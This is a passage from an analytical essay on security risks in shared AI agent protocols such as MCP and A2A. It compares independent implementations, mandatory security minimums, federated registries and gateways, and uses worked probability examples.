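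The Agentic AI Foundation has the most direct interest, since it hosts both MCP and A2A and presents them as parts of one open stack. Anthropic, OpenAI and its other large members also sell products that use these protocols. They know a lot about how the protocols work in practice, but they would lose customers and influence if a rival protocol became popular, so their support for convergence is weak evidence that it is safe.

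In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026), an identity consultant, found less direct duplication than expected between two of the main internet standards bodies, and noted that groups with similar names often work on different problems. If this is true more widely, fragmentation is less of a threat than NIST feared in February. But an agent that needs one standard for discovery, another for identity and a third for payment depends on all three, and if one fails, the others can't replace it.

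The opposing concern, that a single protocol creates a monoculture, comes mainly from security researchers such as Gaire and colleagues and from companies such as OX Security. Some of them also have products to sell. The risk they describe is real, as the unsafe default in MCP's SDKs showed, but the official guidance recommends layers of defense rather than rival protocols.

### Four ways to limit the damage

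Four designs could keep most of the convenience of a shared protocol while limiting how far a failure spreads, but each also makes agents depend on something new.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | New single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specification with independent implementations | A bug in a widely used SDK | Several teams must build and test every version | The specification and its test suite |
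| A mandatory security minimum, with end dates for old versions | Servers that skip protections or never upgrade | Some working tools stop connecting | Whoever sets and enforces the minimum |
| Federated registries | A break-in or bad decision at one registry | Repeated reviews and conflicting names | Anything the registries accept from one another without checking |
| Gateways | Inconsistent permissions and logs within a company | Delay, expense and exposure of private traffic | The gateway |

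### Independent implementations

Independent implementations would help with coding mistakes like Heartbleed, but not with flaws in the specification. If half of a 10% risk came from MCP's specification and half from independent coding mistakes, four equally popular implementations would reduce expected harm from 0.1 to about 0.064, as in the earlier example with a common cause.

MCP's official SDKs belong to one project and shared the unsafe default that OX Security reported. More independence would require separate teams to make their own design decisions and users to spread out across the resulting SDKs. Unlike Ethereum's validators, companies have no financial reason to spread out, and they usually choose an SDK for its programming language.

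Variety also creates security risks, because the differences in interpretation that the NSA found can leave gaps between components that rely on each other. A common test suite can catch such differences, but developers may then fix only what the suite tests. MCP's official SDKs had passed the protocol's test suite despite the omissions that Sun and colleagues found.

### A mandatory minimum with end dates

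A mandatory minimum would turn the most important recommendations into conditions for connecting. Hosts would refuse servers that didn't meet them, and would stop accepting each old version of the protocol on a date announced in advance. MCP's current policy on retiring features doesn't go this far.

Of the four designs, only this one deals directly with abandoned servers across the whole ecosystem. It would also be disruptive. By Wang and colleagues' November figures, a host that refused the old message format would have lost nearly three quarters of the servers with known versions.

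The change would therefore have to come in stages, as it did with HTTPS. Registries could first refuse new listings that support only old versions, which would stop the problem from growing without breaking anything already in use. Hosts could then warn users about old servers, and block them after most active operators had upgraded. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. SDKs with safe defaults would make the minimum much easier to meet.

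Deciding what the minimum should contain is harder, because a host can't tell from the protocol how sensitive a server's data is. The minimum could require a sign-in unless the operator declares the server public, and require that users be shown that declaration. An operator could still lie, but the rule would catch many who forgot to add a sign-in.

A few hosts would have to enforce the minimum, so an error in their rules could cut off thousands of legitimate servers on the same day. They could also write rules that favor their own products. Hosts could reduce the risk of error by publishing the reasons for each rule and testing it first on a small share of connections, but this would not reduce their power. Governments could add pressure through purchasing, but NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

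### Federated registries

In a federation, organizations run their own registries but use a common format and recognize some of one another's entries. A break-in at one registry need not affect everyone, and no single operator can remove a server from the whole market. Official guidance fits this design fairly well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organizations to keep a trusted registry of outside components, and the NSA suggests using MCP's registry service to make approved servers available internally.

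Each registry has to review new entries and updates, which is expensive. Each one also gives attackers another place to publish code under an existing tool's name, unless every name identifies its publisher. The NSA describes systems that could be made to load such code because they looked for the tool by name in both public registries and local software.

Whether a federation is safer than a single registry depends on how users combine the registries' decisions. Suppose that two registries each miss 20% of malicious servers, that their mistakes are independent, and that each wrongly rejects 10% of honest servers.

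| Rule for installing a server | Malicious servers accepted | Honest servers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One registry must approve it | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two registries may approve it | 36% | 1% |
| Both registries must approve it | 4% | 19% |

If every registry in a federation automatically accepts the others' entries, the federation follows the "either" rule and is almost twice as likely as a single registry to accept a malicious server. Requiring two approvals is much safer, and Chrome used a similar rule for certificate logs. However, the 4% figure assumes that the registries' reviews are independent. If both registries used the same scanner, they might miss the same malicious servers, and the second approval would add little protection.

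A federation's single point of failure is whatever its members accept from one another without checking. It may be a feed of new entries or a naming service. In the case of the flaw in separate copies of MCP's registry software, it was a set of sign-in tokens.

### Gateways

A gateway can enforce a company's rules on every server behind it, including old ones that nobody maintains. It is the most direct way to follow the agencies' advice to check each request centrally, and it can apply the same permissions and logging to several protocols. A company can also use one without waiting for the maintainers of MCP to change the specification.

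A gateway for protocol traffic doesn't control an agent's browser or terminal, so a company has to restrict those routes separately. The gateway also adds some delay to each call and may hold the credentials for many services. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

A company also has to decide what happens when its gateway stops working. Letting agents continue without it gives attackers a reason to make it fail, but otherwise one outage stops every agent. The joint guidance favors stopping and asking a person in uncertain situations, which seems right for payments or medical records. An agent that only looks up public information could safely continue.

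Using separate gateways for different kinds of data would limit the damage from a break-in, and storing logs where neither the gateway nor the agents can alter them would help investigators. These precautions work less well if thousands of companies buy the same gateway from one vendor. A faulty update could then stop agents in all of them, as in the CrowdStrike outage. AuthZEN could make it easier to replace the service that makes the gateway's decisions, because different vendors' products would use the same format for requests and decisions.

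A company can set up a gateway and a private registry on its own this year. Independent implementations need long-term funding, and a mandatory minimum needs cooperation from the largest hosts. For most companies, a sensible order would be to narrow their agents' permissions first and then add a gateway, because a gateway with a permissive policy mainly records failures rather than preventing them. Hosts would help most by supporting the mandatory minimum, since no customer can retire an old version for everyone else.
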